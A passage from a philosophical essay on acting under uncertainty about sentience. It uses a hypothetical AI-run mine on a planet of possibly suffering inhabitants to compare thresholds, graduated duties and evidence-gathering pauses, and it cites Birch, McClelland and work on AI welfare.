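The basic rule's 25% threshold for closing the mine came from comparing closure only with doing nothing. When cheaper measures are available, closure is best only above 55%, and doing nothing is best only below 5%. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, proposes similar graduated duties toward artificial systems, which become stronger as the evidence of consciousness does. The first duties include documenting design choices and avoiding gratuitous harm, and later ones include monitoring welfare and reducing unpleasant states. She cites an argument by Jeff Sebo and Robert Long that a probability of about 1 in 1,000 is enough to warrant moral consideration if the possible harm is severe. Under the basic rule, a chance that small would justify closing a mine only if relief were worth over 1,000 times the metal, but it could justify a measure that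 was almost free.

McClelland objects to thresholds because the probabilities are so uncertain that nobody can say which side of a line a being falls on. The objection is weaker against a ladder. If the true chance of suffering is 18% and the AI retunes the drills, it gains 0.09 on average. Drilling only by day would have gained 0.13, so the mistake matters little. The objection remains strong if the AI can't tell 3% from 60%, and McClelland thinks estimates of consciousness in machines are about that unreliable. He would instead ask whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, which ordinary research can investigate. The shelters and the weighted doors are evidence on that question.

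Treating a possible sufferer as a real one isn't always the cautious choice. *Dangers on both sides*, a talk on AI sentience given to the American Philosophical Association, argues that treating chickens better has few drawbacks even if they feel nothing, so uncertainty hardly affects what people should do. But wrongly believing that AI systems can suffer might lead people to abandon methods that keep those systems safe, such as retraining them or deleting dangerous ones. The talk concludes that there is no obvious "cautious" option. The planet is like the chicken case if the settlers want the metal for ornaments, and more like the AI case if they need it to survive.

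The philosopher Żuradzki, in a comment on Birch's book, asks Birch to justify more fully the priority he gives to not overlooking sentience. He also asks Birch to distinguish kinds of risk aversion, because they can lead to different policies. For example, cautious settlers who most fear allowing terrible suffering might close the mine at a 10% chance of it, while cautious settlers who most fear making a sacrifice for nothing might keep the mine open even at 30%.

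### Pauses and permanent decisions

The settlers can correct some mistakes later but not others. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) gives three conditions for precaution: uncertainty about a harm, the possibility that the harm is serious or irreversible, and a greater risk from inaction than from proportionate prevention. Mining can do irreversible harm by killing a species or leveling a sacred mountain. The settlers can also make commitments they cannot undo, such as scrapping their ships or giving up the only launch site.

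A pause keeps both options open. Birch suggests a time-limited ban as one possible response if researchers grow brain tissue that may be able to feel. He also recommends that, once a humane way of hastening death exists, doctors normally wait for a brain-injured patient's condition to stabilize before deciding whether to withdraw life-sustaining treatment.

A pause can also produce evidence, because the AI can see what changes when the drills stop. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 similar planets have suffering inhabitants, and that each mine would run for 20 years, with the gains and losses in the table spread evenly over that time. At a 20% chance of suffering, the AI does best by either drilling only by day or retuning, and each option is worth 150 over all the planets. Suppose instead that it first stops the drills for a year and watches how the inhabitants sleep and how many painkillers they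 buy. The results suggest pain on 70% of the planets where there is pain and on 20% of those where there is none.

The results then point to pain on 300 planets, of which 140 (47%) actually have suffering inhabitants. Of the other 700, 60 (about 9%) do. According to the table, the AI should retune the drills on the 300 and drill only by day on the 700. After subtracting the loss caused by the pause, the total is about 285, nearly twice the value of deciding at once. If the study had revealed nothing, the pause would have reduced the original 150 by less than 18. The actual loss would be smaller, because the ore will still be there a year later.

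The calculation assumes that the inhabitants don't know what the AI is watching. If they know that buying fewer painkillers during the pause will get the drills retuned or the mine closed, those who want the settlers gone will buy fewer. A pause tempts them less than a permanent closure because it gives them back the land for only a year, but 20 pauses in a row would amount to a closure. The AI could prevent this by granting another pause only when there is new evidence.

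The AI can put off its decision without pausing the drills, but then any beings the drills hurt will suffer while it investigates. It can stop the drills later, but it can't undo a year of agony. On the other hand, a colony that is running out of air can't wait a year for metal.

Waiting also helps only with questions that evidence can answer. A year-long pause might show that the hum disturbs the inhabitants' sleep, or that they will walk a mile to avoid it, but not whether they are conscious. McClelland doubts that science will settle such questions soon. The settlers should therefore set an end date for the pause and decide in advance what the AI will do if the doubt remains. Given the numbers in the table, the AI should retune and restart the drills if it still thinks there is a 30% chance of suffering when the year ends.
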